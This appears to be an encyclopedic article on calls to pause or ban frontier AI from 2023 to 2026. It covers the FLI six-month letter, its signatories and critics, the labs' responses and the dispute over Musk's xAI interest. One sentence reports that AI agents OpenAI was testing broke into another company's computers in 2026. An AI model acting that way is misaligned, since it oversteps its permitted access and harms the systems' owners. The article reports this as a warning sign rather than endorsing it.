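# Calls to pause or prohibit frontier AI, 2023 to 2026

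## What the calls were about and when they were made

Between March 2023 and December 2026, a widening group of people called for a halt or slowdown in the development of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems at a given date and the work of building stronger ones. In March 2023 the frontier was OpenAI's GPT-4, which was long out of date by late 2026. Researchers and campaigners made the first calls in the spring of 2023. By the autumn of 2026, members of the US Congress and the British Parliament had introduced bills, and the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI, which build these systems, were also asking for limits. The calls ranged from a six-month pause on one kind of computation to a permanent ban on one kind of machine.

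### Models, training runs and compute

A large model is a long formula whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Engineers start with random values and run a program that corrects them, rather than choosing each number themselves. The model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text, and the program measures the error and shifts each number slightly to reduce it. After trillions of predictions, the model can write fluent text and working code. Further training usually follows, in which the program strengthens the kinds of answer that people or automatic checks have marked as good.

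A training run is the whole computation that produces a model. For a frontier model, it takes weeks or months on thousands of specialised chips, and nobody knows in advance exactly what the finished model will be able to do. Most campaigners target training in large part because of this uncertainty.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations in a run. A common rule of thumb puts it at about six operations per parameter per token:

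C ≈ 6 × N × D

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training text. Training a model with 100 billion parameters (10^11) on 2 trillion tokens (2 × 10^12) takes roughly 1.2 × 10^24 operations, and a run with ten times as many operations passes 10^25.

Total training compute appeals to people who draft rules because a developer can calculate it before the run starts, from the number of chips and the days they are booked for. A model's abilities can't be tested until the model exists. Large runs are also hard to hide, since they need buildings full of chips and a great deal of electricity. And up to 2023, more compute had fairly reliably produced more capable models. Staff of the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a US non-profit, wrote in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that most researchers "currently" accepted total computation as a good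 proxy for a system's power, and suggested that a pause could apply to runs above some threshold.

The word "currently" was a sensible hedge, because a compute threshold that catches every frontier model in one year may miss equally capable models a few years later. Better algorithms produce the same ability with fewer training operations, and developers have since learned to get more out of a finished model by letting it compute for longer on each question, which adds nothing to its training compute. Even at the time, outsiders could only estimate where a threshold set at GPT-4's level would fall, because OpenAI had not published how much compute it used to train the model.

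Stopping training is different from stopping release or use. Training creates a model, release makes it available to customers, and use means running it afterwards. Stopping only training would leave ChatGPT and its rivals working but prevent stronger successors. Stopping only release would let companies keep building stronger models and running them in-house. FLI's staff said explicitly that their proposed pause would not affect products already on the market or AI research in general.

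The case for acting at the training stage is that a finished model is a file. Its developer can copy it, a thief can steal it, and the developer's staff can use it to work on the next model before any customer has seen it. By 2026, executives were also worried about in-house use. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for a law requiring risk assessments when a company begins training a new frontier model and again when it begins using one internally, according to the Japanese news report *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (Mynavi News, 2026).

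### Pause, moratorium, prohibition and pacing

A pause is a halt meant to end after a fixed time or once a stated condition is met. The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months.

A moratorium is a pause imposed by law or government. The 2023 letter called on governments to impose one if the labs did not quickly agree to pause.

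A prohibition is a ban that stays in force by default. Most of the proposed prohibitions concern superintelligence, AI that far outperforms humans at nearly all cognitive tasks (the exact wording differs between documents). Some are conditional, such as the "Statement on Superintelligence", which FLI published on 22 October 2025. It would forbid development until there was broad scientific consensus that it could proceed safely and controllably, and strong public support. Others would be permanent. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reported that Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, had proposed such a ban on superintelligent AI.

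In 2026, AI company staff and executives adopted the newer term "pacing" for slowing frontier development without stopping it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argued that stopping or pausing was neither feasible nor desirable, but that developers now had to slow down enough to get through a dangerous period safely. For example, his company, Anthropic, delayed the start of pretraining for its next model from November 2026 to January 2027, while continuing smaller-scale research. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of a training run.

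These terms overlap. Anthropic's delay was literally a pause in one kind of work at one company, and a pause "until it is safe" could last as long as any prohibition if nobody ever shows that it is safe. It is probably more useful to distinguish the terms by what happens if nobody acts. When a six-month pause ends, training resumes by default. Under a prohibition, nothing resumes until the people who want to build have persuaded everyone else. With voluntary pacing, the developer decides how much to slow down.

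Politicians have sometimes mixed the terms too. Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, used "pause" in the title of *Pause AI Development NOW* (Sanders, 2026). The bill that he and Casar introduced later that month combined a permanent prohibition on superintelligence with a moratorium on advanced AI development until federal safeguards were in place.

### How things stood in March 2023

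OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. The company's chatbot, ChatGPT, had been a commercial success since the previous November. Microsoft had built OpenAI's technology into its search engine in February, and Google and Anthropic both opened rival chatbots in March. Very few organisations could train a model at GPT-4's level, as FLI's staff noted. They named OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, as companies that had acknowledged the risks.

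No country had a law on the training of frontier models. The European Union's AI Act was still a draft, designed around the uses of AI. Whether it should cover general-purpose models at all was still disputed, and FLI's president had testified to the European Parliament on the question a year earlier. In the United States, the main federal document was a voluntary risk-management framework.

AI researchers had signed joint statements before, and the Future of Life Institute (FLI) had organised the two best known. MIT physicist Max Tegmark founded FLI in 2014 with Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and the researchers Anthony Aguirre, Viktoriya Krakovna and Meia Chita-Tegmark. Its stated purpose is to steer transformative technology towards benefiting life and away from extreme large-scale risks. Elon Musk funded its first research grants, and a 2021 gift from the programmer Vitalik Buterin created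 its endowment. According to FLI's *Finances*, it takes no money from AI companies and spent $46.2 million in 2025.

The earlier of the two statements grew out of a conference in Puerto Rico at the start of January 2015, and the Future of Life Institute (FLI) announced it on 11 January. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) recommended more research on making AI systems do what people want them to do, and attached a list of topics ranging from law and economics to computer security. It did not call for any work to stop, which probably explains why such a wide range of people signed it, including Musk, Stephen Hawking, the three founders of DeepMind, and the machine-learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun. Eliezer Yudkowsky also signed it, and eight years later he demanded that governments shut down large training runs.

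In 2017, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) gathered researchers at Asilomar, California, and drew up the 23 *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017). Several of them foreshadow later disputes. The fifth is that teams should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety. The twenty-second would place AI systems that improve or copy themselves under strict controls. The twenty-third is that superintelligence should be developed only for the benefit of all humanity, which assumes that someone may develop it.

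Biologists halted experiments with recombinant DNA before they met at Asilomar in 1975 to agree on safety rules, and staff at the Future of Life Institute (FLI) cited that halt in 2023 to defend the pause they were proposing. The 2017 Asilomar principles include no such halt. California's legislature endorsed the principles unanimously in August 2018, according to FLI's *Our history*, but the endorsement put no duty on any developer.

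The twentieth principle holds that advanced AI could profoundly change the history of life on Earth and needs planning and management to match. The 2023 letter repeats this almost word for word in its opening paragraph, adds that such planning is not happening, and calls for a pause.

### The main calls by date

The first two calls came within about two weeks of GPT-4's release. Most of the others came in the autumn of 2026, after AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's computers that summer. Sanders opened his post with messages from those agents. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026), Andrea Miotti, who leads the campaign group ControlAI, urged governments not to wait for another warning like the break-in. In late November, Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona argued in a post on X that Congress could not wait until 2027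 to act, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. OpenAI's statement *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, came out on 30 November, the same day as Amodei's second essay.

| Date | Who called | For what | On whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 March 2023 | FLI and the signatories of its open letter | A pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | All AI labs; failing them, governments |
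| 29 March 2023 | Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Time*, magazine | An indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs | Governments |
| From May 2023 | PauseAI, a new protest group | A global pause in training the most powerful systems | Governments |
| September 2025 | Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, in a book | An international halt to work on superintelligence | Governments |
| 22 October 2025 | FLI and the signatories of its Statement | A prohibition on superintelligence until science and the public agree to lift it | Nobody by name |
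| March 2026 | A coalition that FLI organised, in the Pro-Human AI Declaration | Among other measures, a prohibition on superintelligence until proven safe | Lawmakers, in effect |
| September 2026 | Sanders, in a post on 3 September and then with Casar in a bill | A halt to advanced AI until safeguards exist; a permanent ban on superintelligence | US Congress |
| September 2026 | Alex Sobel, a British MP, in a private member's bill | A prohibition on superintelligence | UK Parliament |
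| September 2026 | Dario Amodei, in his first essay on pacing | Outside evaluators inside companies, and an agreed pace of development | AI companies and democratic governments |
| 23 September 2026 | Miotti | A prohibition on superintelligence | Governments |
| Late November 2026 | Yassamin Ansari | A pause in advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence | US Congress |
| 30 November 2026 | Amodei, in his second essay | A law with safety tests and a waiting period before a new model helps to build the next | Lawmakers |
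| 30 November 2026 | Altman and Brockman, for OpenAI | Limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people | AI developers, through shared standards |
| 1 December 2026 | Casar and Sanders, in reply to Amodei | Passage of their bill | US Congress |

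## The six-month pause letter of March 2023

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) dated its open letter 22 March 2023, though most people first saw it on 28 or 29 March. Its staff wrote the letter after consulting Yoshua Bengio, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell and the heads of several AI non-profits. According to FLI's 31 March FAQ, the other signatories had no part in drafting it and heard of it only when FLI asked them to sign.

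### What FLI asked for

In support of a pause, FLI quoted a recent OpenAI statement that it might "at some point" be important to get independent review before training future systems, and for the most advanced developers to agree to limit the growth of their compute. FLI said that this point had arrived. It also posed four questions, about propaganda, the automation of jobs, machines that might replace humans, and the loss of control over civilisation, and it objected to leaving such decisions to unelected technology executives. It concluded that people should develop powerful AI only once they are confident that its effects will be good and its risks manageable. That rule has no time limit, and taken literally it would require a pause much longer than six months.

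FLI addressed its request to "all AI labs", but the pause would have affected them very unequally. OpenAI would have had to hold back a successor to GPT-4, while a lab with a weaker model could have kept training until it matched GPT-4.

How unequally the pause would have restricted labs depends on the meaning of "more powerful than GPT-4". The journalist Kahn (2023), in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*, pointed out straight away that the letter doesn't define power. In the FAQ, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) substituted "larger than GPT-4" and offered training compute as a measure, without naming a number. FLI's *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023), a brief for governments published in April, included an estimate by Ben Cottier of the research group Epoch that GPT-4 took about eight times as much compute as the next-largest model, Google's Minerva.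 If he was right, every lab except OpenAI could have made its biggest known training run several times bigger during the pause without breaking the terms.

FLI was inconsistent about the length of the pause. The letter called for "at least 6 months" and the FAQ for "6 months", while the April brief said labs should pause until they had protocols to ensure that their systems were safe beyond a reasonable doubt. Nobody in 2023 knew how to prove to a criminal court's standard that a future model would be safe, so a lab that took the brief literally might never have restarted. FLI acknowledged that its plans would take longer than six months, but *Policymaking in the Pause* argued that a halt would at least keep the technology from advancing while governments laid the foundations.

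The pause was also to be "public and verifiable, and include all key actors". Kahn noted that FLI had not explained how anyone would verify it, and the April brief seems intended to fill that gap. The brief proposed that governments monitor compute use in data centres, that chip suppliers and cloud companies check who their customers are, and that chip firmware alert regulators to unauthorised large runs. Almost none of this existed. The United States had required export licences for advanced chips since 2022, but only for certain destinations, and companies there were already getting round the rule by renting compute from cloud providers. A pause would therefore have relied mostly on the companies' own assurances for its first six months.

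FLI called for a government moratorium if the labs did not agree to a pause quickly, but set no deadline and named no government. The brief's seven recommendations to policymakers do not include a moratorium, although FLI still described a pause as necessary in the conclusion.

FLI proposed that during the pause, labs and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, which outsiders would audit, and researchers would turn to making existing systems more accurate, interpretable and trustworthy. Developers would also help governments establish AI regulators, systems for tracking large computing facilities and labelling synthetic media, certification, liability rules, public funding for safety research, and institutions to cope with economic and political disruption.

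The April brief has more detail on several of these. Accredited auditors would certify high-risk general-purpose models before release. Developers would have to complete a risk assessment before getting access to large amounts of compute, and they would be strictly liable for harm, so victims would not have to prove negligence. Developers would also have to watermark their models so they could trace stolen copies; Meta's LLaMA had leaked online that March. FLI put the number of people working full-time on AI safety at about 100 worldwide, compared with nearly $100 billion of private investment in AI in 2022. It wanted any new national AI laboratory to devote at least a quarter of its resources to safety. Governments could have done most of this without a pause, and several of the letter's critics supported parts of it.

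### Who signed, and how many

Kahn counted more than 1,100 names on 29 March, including Bengio, a Turing Award winner, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Pinterest co-founder Evan Sharp. Russell, the historian Yuval Noah Harari, the politician Andrew Yang and some DeepMind engineers also signed, according to Computing's *1000 researchers, CEOs*. So did Elon Musk and Emad Mostaque, who had AI companies of their own. *The movement to put the brakes on generative A.I. gains steam* (Mathews, 2023) found a handful of signatories who gave Google or Microsoft as their employer, and none from OpenAI.

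The list grew to about 1,300 names by 30 March, according to Mathews, and FLI claimed over 20,000 by mid-April and over 30,000 in September. The counter on the letter's page later stood at 31,810. In the FAQ, FLI also claimed that the signatories included more than 1,800 chief executives and 1,500 professors. FLI kept updating the page and probably added those figures after 31 March, when critics put the whole list at "more than 2,000".

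*Why They're Worried*, by two MIT students, Struckman and Kupiec (2023), reported that the letter had gathered over 50,000 signatures in under two months. FLI's own totals were still well below that four months later. The most likely explanation is that the students counted everyone who had filled in the form, while FLI published only the names it had checked. This is a guess, because the students cite only the letter itself for the number. FLI's lower figure is therefore safer to use.

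FLI had trouble verifying signatures. In the first days people signed with names that were not their own, and FLI had to remove the names of Sam Altman of OpenAI and Bill Gates, Hendrix (2023) reported in *AI Researchers, Executives Call for Pause on Training New Systems*. When he wrote on 29 March, the list still included the film character John Wick, described as a massage therapist. PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* also reports false signatures for Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping. FLI said that someone had shared the letter on social media before the embargo ended, and that others had then maliciously added names before it was ready to publish. It introduced checks on new signatories and vouched for the famous names at the top of the list, but this gives little assurance about the tens of thousands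 below them.

### Why the experts signed

Struckman and Kupiec asked signatories about their views, because a signature on a public letter is weak evidence of what the signatory believes. They did the study for an MIT course in the spring of 2023, and it has not been peer reviewed. They emailed the first hundred signatories whose addresses they could find, plus nearly all the early ones with an MIT connection. Their 143 emails brought 37 responses, a rate of about 26%. They spoke to 21 people, and the rest filled in one of two online forms. The respondents came from five continents and included retired academics, active researchers, law professors and company heads. All of them read and approved the way the students presented their views.

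Almost none of these signatories had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, doubted that anybody who signed had really expected one. Struckman and Kupiec reported that a large majority did not envisage the apocalyptic scenario in parts of the letter. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, signed although he "disagreed with almost every line", and one anonymous signatory admitted to not having read the whole letter.

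These signatories thought AI companies were moving too fast, but they wanted to reach different audiences. Some were addressing the developers. Peter Reiner, who studies neuroethics at the University of British Columbia, hoped the letter would give cautious companies some cover. He thought such companies might have slowed down a little, though he said it was impossible to know. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics in Bristol, wanted to reach regulators because he thought a thousand signatures would change nothing by themselves. Others wanted to reach the public. James Koppel, who worries most about human extinction, said he would do a lot to convince one person to take the risks more seriously.

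They worried mostly about near-term harms: convincing falsehoods, political manipulation, people growing attached to chatbots, fraud with cloned voices, lost jobs, and the concentration of money and power in a few companies. They shared a more basic complaint that developers were releasing systems without being able to explain them. Andrew Barto, a founder of reinforcement learning (training by reward), said that a civil engineer with a new kind of bridge would not simply build it and let the public try it out.

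They disagreed more about remedies than about the risks that worried them. All of them thought the free market could not handle AI alone, but Perilli did not want OpenAI or anyone else to stop work, and Barto wanted strict rules for industry that left research free. Vardi and Phillip Isola of MIT raised the idea of controls like those on nuclear and biological weapons. Koppel would not have allowed anything stronger than GPT-4, arguing that even a 1% chance of wiping out humanity is too high.

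Thirty-seven volunteers can't represent 30,000 signatories, and the over-sampling of MIT skews the group further. Most of the dated interviews took place between 20 April and 8 May, when the letter had already drawn heavy criticism and no lab had paused, so hindsight may have influenced those who said they had never expected a pause. Still, FLI had approached most of them personally, and they had little reason to play down their support for a letter they had signed. The finding that many of them wanted attention for present problems more than the pause itself is probably sound.

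### Objections and replies

Some of the letter's angriest critics had been warning about large language models for years. In 2021, Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell published "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a much-cited paper on the harms of building ever larger models. On 31 March 2023 they replied to the letter through DAIR (2023), the research institute Gebru founded. They agreed with several of the letter's recommendations, noting that they had made some of them first, but thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these proposals. They wanted regulators to work on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices.

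Bender argued on Twitter, in posts that Kahn quoted, that the dangers were the concentration of power, the reproduction of oppression, and damage to the information ecosystem and the environment, and had never been "too powerful A.I." She also thought hype helped the companies sell their products. The Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan likewise expected the letter to benefit the firms it was supposed to restrain. He saw a more mundane risk in people connecting error-prone models to the internet through plug-ins, because the errors would cost somebody money or hurt them.

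FLI replied in its FAQ that discrimination, misinformation and the other present harms were real, that it had backed the EU's AI Act and other measures against them, and that nobody had to choose between the two sets of problems. On the charge of hype, it said it assumed that human-level AI was possible and might come sooner than many expected. It acknowledged that it might be wrong, but said the stakes were too high to ignore the possibility. This only partly answered the critics, who had complained that the two concerns competed for news coverage and committee hearings, which can happen even if they are compatible in principle. But the critics also made the letter sound more remote from the present than it was. Its first two questions were about propaganda and jobs, and the signatories whom Struckman and Kupiec interviewed worried about much the same things as Bender did.

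FLI had cited "Stochastic Parrots" in support of the letter, which made the quarrel more awkward for it. Mitchell, by then at the AI company Hugging Face, complained in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that FLI had treated questionable ideas as given and set priorities that suited its own backers. The Musk Foundation had given FLI about $4.2 million in 2021, according to PC Gamer. Citing researchers doesn't imply that they endorse the conclusion, and Bender herself described the paper as a warning against a headlong rush to ever larger models. The paper supported FLI on that point, but it was an odd choice for a letter about "digital minds" that might outsmart people.

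Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University computer scientist who had advised the White House, liked the idea of a pause but not the letter's version. He told Hendrix that a pause should also cover systems already in use and include a plan for what would happen next. FLI had deliberately excluded existing products to keep the request narrow, but a halt to training would not have addressed concerns about how ChatGPT was affecting people that spring.

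Andrew Ng, a pioneer of deep learning who ran the start-up Landing AI, rejected the moratorium outright, as did LeCun. Ng called it "a terrible idea" because advanced AI was already helping people in education, healthcare and food. He saw no realistic way to stop the labs without government enforcement, and thought it would be anti-competitive and set a terrible precedent for governments to pause technologies they did not understand.

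Ng's first point is the weaker one. The applications he described already existed and could have continued, so a pause would only have delayed by half a year whatever a stronger model might have added. He and FLI disagreed less about enforcement than it sounded. FLI conceded in its fallback clause that the labs might not stop by themselves. Benjamin Kuipers, a signatory at the University of Michigan, thought a voluntary pause unlikely partly because no company trusted the others to keep to it. FLI hoped that a simultaneous public commitment by all the companies would remove the pressure to keep going. If that failed, it argued in *Policymaking in the Pause*, governments could control compute, partly because the supply chain for advanced chips is highly centralised. That may well be true over several years, but governments had no such controls in the spring of 2023, and Ng was right that nobody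 could have enforced a six-month pause that began immediately.

In April 2023 Altman objected that the letter was "missing most technical nuance about where we need the pause". Mitchell, from the opposite camp, made the same complaint, telling Reuters that it was unclear what counted as more powerful than GPT-4. FLI never put a figure on its compute measure in either the FAQ or the brief. This was a serious omission for a pause meant to be verifiable, because a lab can't comply with an unspecified limit and an auditor can't check compliance.

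Other objections concerned competition. A blog post, *The hypocritical call to pause giant AI*, argued that FLI had drawn the line exactly at OpenAI's best product, which gave other companies, including many that employed signatories, time to improve theirs. Gates, whose name pranksters had put on the list, said in April that he didn't think asking one particular group to pause would solve the problem. Others worried about foreign competitors, especially China. FLI replied that nobody "wins" by building a powerful system they can't control, and that six months was too short for other countries to catch up. Russell added that it was in no country's interest for any country to release such systems.

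Whether this is convincing depends on how dangerous the next model would have been. Someone who expected GPT-4's successor to be an ordinary product with commercial and military value had no reason to accept Russell's premise. FLI's point about time is better, because on Cottier's estimate the nearest published model was a long way behind GPT-4. But it only applies to a pause that ended after six months. If labs had waited until their systems were safe beyond a reasonable doubt, rivals who did not wait could have had years to catch up.

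### What the laboratories did

No major laboratory announced a pause. OpenAI, Microsoft and Google had not commented when Kahn's article came out. An Anthropic spokesperson said it was helpful that people were beginning to debate different approaches to safety, and pointed him to an earlier post on the company blog.

In mid-April, Altman said that an earlier version of the letter had claimed OpenAI was training GPT-5, and added, "We are not and won't for some time." He was describing a schedule under which OpenAI, the company the letter affected most, was apparently not doing what the signatories wanted stopped. He did not commit OpenAI to that schedule for six months, offer any way to check it, or connect it to new safety protocols. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. Google told developers in May 2023 that it was training Gemini, its next family of models, and released the first of them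 that December. Outsiders could not tell whether any Gemini run had used more compute than GPT-4's training before the six months ended.

On 30 May, the Future of Life Institute (2023) wrote that there had been "no hint of a pause, or even a slowdown", and that competition had grown fiercer. In September, it wrote in its newsletter issue *Our Pause Letter, Six Months Later* that the pause had "never materialized" and that the race between companies had, if anything, intensified.

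Max Tegmark, FLI's president, told The Guardian (2023) that executives had not stopped because they were in a "race to the bottom", and that he had never expected the letter to stop them. FLI's co-founder Jaan Tallinn said in FLI's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation on Advanced AI* (2023) that he had supported the letter to make experts' growing fears known and to see how people responded. Such explanations are convenient after a request has failed, but they match what signatories had told Struckman and Kupiec in interviews that spring. Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, called the letter "virtue signalling".

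FLI considered the public response a success. It credited the letter with starting a global conversation about AI risk, and listed congressional hearings, emergency White House meetings and a stronger draft of the EU's AI Act among later developments. Signatories disagreed about how much this was worth. Russell had once imagined humanity sending an out-of-office reply to an alien civilisation's email warning that it was coming. After the letter, he said, people had come back to the office and read the email. The psychologist Gary Marcus saw "lots of photo opportunities, but not enough action", saying that no new laws had passed and no major company had committed to disclosing its training data.

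By then FLI was asking governments for more permanent measures than a pause. That September it recommended requiring owners of large computing facilities to register them, having auditors examine powerful systems, and requiring developers to get a licence before deploying such a system, which they would receive only if they proved it safe.

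## Signatories who were building frontier AI themselves

Several signatories of the 2023 letter ran companies that trained AI models, or were about to. Elon Musk had just founded xAI, Emad Mostaque ran Stability AI, and Zhang Peng ran the Chinese developer Zhipu. Connor Leahy, who headed a smaller lab, Conjecture, was also among the first to sign, according to Kahn. Critics soon questioned these signatories' motives.

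### The charge and who made it

Because the Future of Life Institute (FLI) set the limit at GPT-4's level, a pause would have held OpenAI in place while its rivals caught up. Musk stood to gain as a rival, and he has been accused of signing for that reason. The potential benefit doesn't prove his motive, which needs separate evidence.

On 30 March, the San Francisco news site SFist (2023) published an early, rude version of the claim that signatories were acting out of self-interest. Its writer thought Musk was almost certainly trying to "kneecap" OpenAI out of sour grapes, and suspected that the Google and Microsoft executives on the list wanted time to improve their own products. The suspicion about the executives was weak, because few signatories gave either company as their employer, and a freeze would also have hurt Microsoft, which had put billions of dollars into OpenAI.

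Reid Hoffman thought many parts of the letter were well-intentioned, but summed up the rest as "Everyone else slow down, so I can speed up", according to TweakTown's *LinkedIn co-founder comes out against Elon Musk and his mentality towards AI*. He also argued that larger models were easier to align with human interests, which would make slowing down less safe. Hoffman had a stake in AI himself, as he sat on Microsoft's board and had co-founded the chatbot company Inflection AI.

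FLI's president, Max Tegmark, told Reuters he found the accusation "quite hilarious". He said Musk had played no role in drafting the letter and that it was "not about one company".

### Elon Musk and xAI

Musk incorporated X.AI in Nevada on 9 March 2023, according to a state business filing that IndustryWeek reported. That was five days before OpenAI released GPT-4, 13 days before the date on the letter and less than three weeks before the letter became public. The filing shows that the company came first, although the live coverage in *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle* says Musk signed the letter shortly before he incorporated the company.

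By then Twitter, which Musk owned, had also hired two former DeepMind researchers. More than a month after those hires, in April, reporters learned that he had bought about 10,000 GPUs, the chips used to train large models. According to Engadget's *Elon Musk reportedly bought thousands of GPUs for a Twitter AI project*, an insider took the purchase as a sign that Musk was "committed" to the effort. Data Center Dynamics put the cost in the tens of millions of dollars and said it was unclear whether Musk or Twitter had paid. It is also unclear whether he ordered the chips before or after he signed.

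Elon Musk announced xAI publicly on 12 July 2023. In November he said that subscribers to the most expensive tier of X (formerly Twitter) would get access to Grok, xAI's chatbot, and that investors in X would own a quarter of xAI (Fortune, 2023). He was still warning people about AI. A Fortune (2023) article that month described xAI's plans alongside his prediction that AI would hit people "like an asteroid".

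xAI later grew very quickly. OpenAI's lawyers wrote in 2025 that it had built a supercomputer called Colossus, with 100,000 GPUs, in three months. That is ten times the number in the Twitter purchase, and Musk reportedly planned to expand it tenfold again. When his rocket company SpaceX acquired xAI in February 2026, the deal reportedly valued it at around $250 billion, according to TIME (2026), compared with $852 billion for OpenAI in its latest valuation.

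Musk said at a technology conference in France in June 2023 that he "didn't think anyone would actually agree to the pause" but signed to put his view on record, Fortune (2023) reported. Other signatories told Struckman and Kupiec much the same. If that is true, it weakens the charge, because a signatory who expected everyone to ignore the pause could not count on gaining six months from it. But Musk said this after the letter had failed, and a month before he announced his own company. The letter could also have hurt OpenAI without stopping it, by making its work look reckless.

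### How OpenAI used the letter in court

Musk sued OpenAI in a California court in February 2024, withdrew the case in June and sued again in federal court in August. He argued that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman had betrayed the non-profit mission he had donated money to support. In counterclaims filed in April 2025, OpenAI (2025) described the letter as an early move in a campaign to destroy the company. Its lawyers wrote that the effect of the pause would have been "to stall OpenAI while all others, most notably Musk, caught up".

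OpenAI's lawyers connected the letter to Musk's later actions. They alleged that a few weeks after it came out, his personal lawyer demanded confidential documents from OpenAI, presenting Musk as a concerned former donor and director and not mentioning xAI. They also alleged that Musk criticised OpenAI on national television two weeks after getting access. These allegations come from an opponent with a great deal of money at stake. xAI's incorporation date is on public record, but the lawyers inferred the motive from the sequence of events.

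The case went to trial in Oakland in April 2026. *Elon Musk's courtroom showdown with Sam Altman started this week* (Delouya, Gold and Maruf, 2026) reported that OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, asked Musk whether he had disclosed his own AI company when he signed the letter. Musk answered that it was "just an open, non-binding letter" signed by hundreds of other people, which is true but doesn't explain why he didn't disclose xAI. According to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026), Savitt implied over hours of questioning that Musk's fears grew whenever somebody else was in control.

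Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers did not let the parties argue before the jury about whether AI endangers humanity. Fortune (2026) reported that she told them a federal court might hold such a trial one day, but that this was not it. In May the jury found that Musk had missed a three-year deadline for suing. It therefore made no finding about why he had signed the letter, and the court never considered whether the fears in it were justified.

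### Emad Mostaque and Stability AI

Mostaque's company, Stability AI, had helped create Stable Diffusion, a popular program that generates images from written descriptions. The company therefore competed less directly with OpenAI than xAI did, since GPT-4 was mainly a language model. Stability released its first language models in April 2023, but they had at most 7 billion parameters and were far below the limit in the letter.

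In May, Mostaque told the BBC that he worried about AI agents that were more capable than people, beyond human control and connected to the internet. He thought AI could, in the worst case, control humanity, though he expected it to find humans "a bit boring" and leave. Fortune (2023) pointed out that his company was meanwhile "racing ahead" with new products. Nothing he was building came close to GPT-4, so he was not breaking the terms of the pause, and signing did not require him to give anything up.

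Emad Mostaque resigned as CEO of Stability AI in March 2024. Coatue Management, one of the company's largest investors, had called for his resignation, and senior staff had been leaving for months, according to Fortune (2024). Mostaque said that his shares gave him too much power over the company and that he wanted to work on decentralised AI, as reported in The Decoder's *Stability AI CEO Emad Mostaque steps down to focus on decentralized AI*. His concern about power fits the letter's complaint about leaving big decisions to unelected technology executives, but his explanation was also a face-saving one for a chief executive under pressure from investors.

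Mostaque also signed FLI's 2025 Statement, when he no longer ran Stability AI. The Statement does not set a limit at any company's current product, so it would be hard to argue that he signed it to keep OpenAI at its current level. This is modest evidence that he was sincere in 2023.

### Zhang Peng and Zhipu

FLI's list gives the name in Western order, as Peng Zhang. If the entry is genuine, he is the chief executive of Zhipu, a Beijing company that originated at Tsinghua University. Zhipu introduced its chatbot, ChatGLM, in the same month as the letter. In January 2024 it released GLM-4, which it described as close to GPT-4 in ability, and in July 2025 it released GLM-4.5, whose weights anyone can download.

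Zhipu was well behind OpenAI in March 2023, so Zhang had the same potential interest in a pause as Musk did. But even if Zhipu's own comparison is accurate, the company took about ten months after the letter to approach GPT-4. A six-month pause would have ended before then, which supports FLI's earlier claim about foreign competitors.

### Testing the charge

The most common evidence that these signatories were insincere is that they kept building after they signed. This is weak evidence, because a sincere developer might do the same. It could want everyone to stop but still prefer racing to stopping alone while others continue. Until a rule binds everyone, such a developer will keep building, just as a cynical competitor would. The Future of Life Institute suggested in its FAQ that the leading labs were in this position, as it believed they would like a pause but felt pressure to continue.

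This reply works better for a company that already exists than for a new one. By founding xAI, Musk added another competitor to the race he was asking others to stop. He might have answered as he did at the trial, where he said he funded OpenAI because Google's approach to safety worried him and there had to be a "counterpoint" to it. But anyone who distrusts the existing labs can use that argument to start another one.

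Better evidence would be what a signatory said before he had a company to protect, whether he disclosed his interest, and whether he supported rules that would restrict his own firm. The strongest evidence would be whether he still wanted a pause once his company was in the lead. None of these companies was ahead of OpenAI in 2023, so signing the letter could not show that.

Musk's record shows both concern about AI and a wish to lead its development. He signed FLI's 2015 statement and paid for its first research grants eight years before he founded xAI, so his concern was not new in March 2023. But he has wanted to run the leading lab for nearly as long. In 2016 he complained in an email that OpenAI might not be moving fast enough to catch up with DeepMind, and OpenAI alleged that in 2017 he demanded majority ownership and initial control of a planned for-profit company. In August 2024 he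 wrote on X that California should probably pass SB 1047, a bill that would have put safety duties on developers of the largest models. The bill would have applied to xAI, and OpenAI opposed it. His support for it is probably the best evidence that he was willing to accept a rule that also bound him.

The strongest evidence against Elon Musk is his silence about xAI. FLI's list described him as the head of SpaceX, Tesla and Twitter, and readers in March 2023 had no way of knowing that he had just incorporated an AI company. New companies often keep quiet for ordinary commercial reasons, but Musk had a particular duty to disclose that he was competing with the companies he was asking to pause. The dates prove that he had an undisclosed interest, but not that he signed because of it. He may well have been both afraid of the technology and glad to see OpenAI slowed down.

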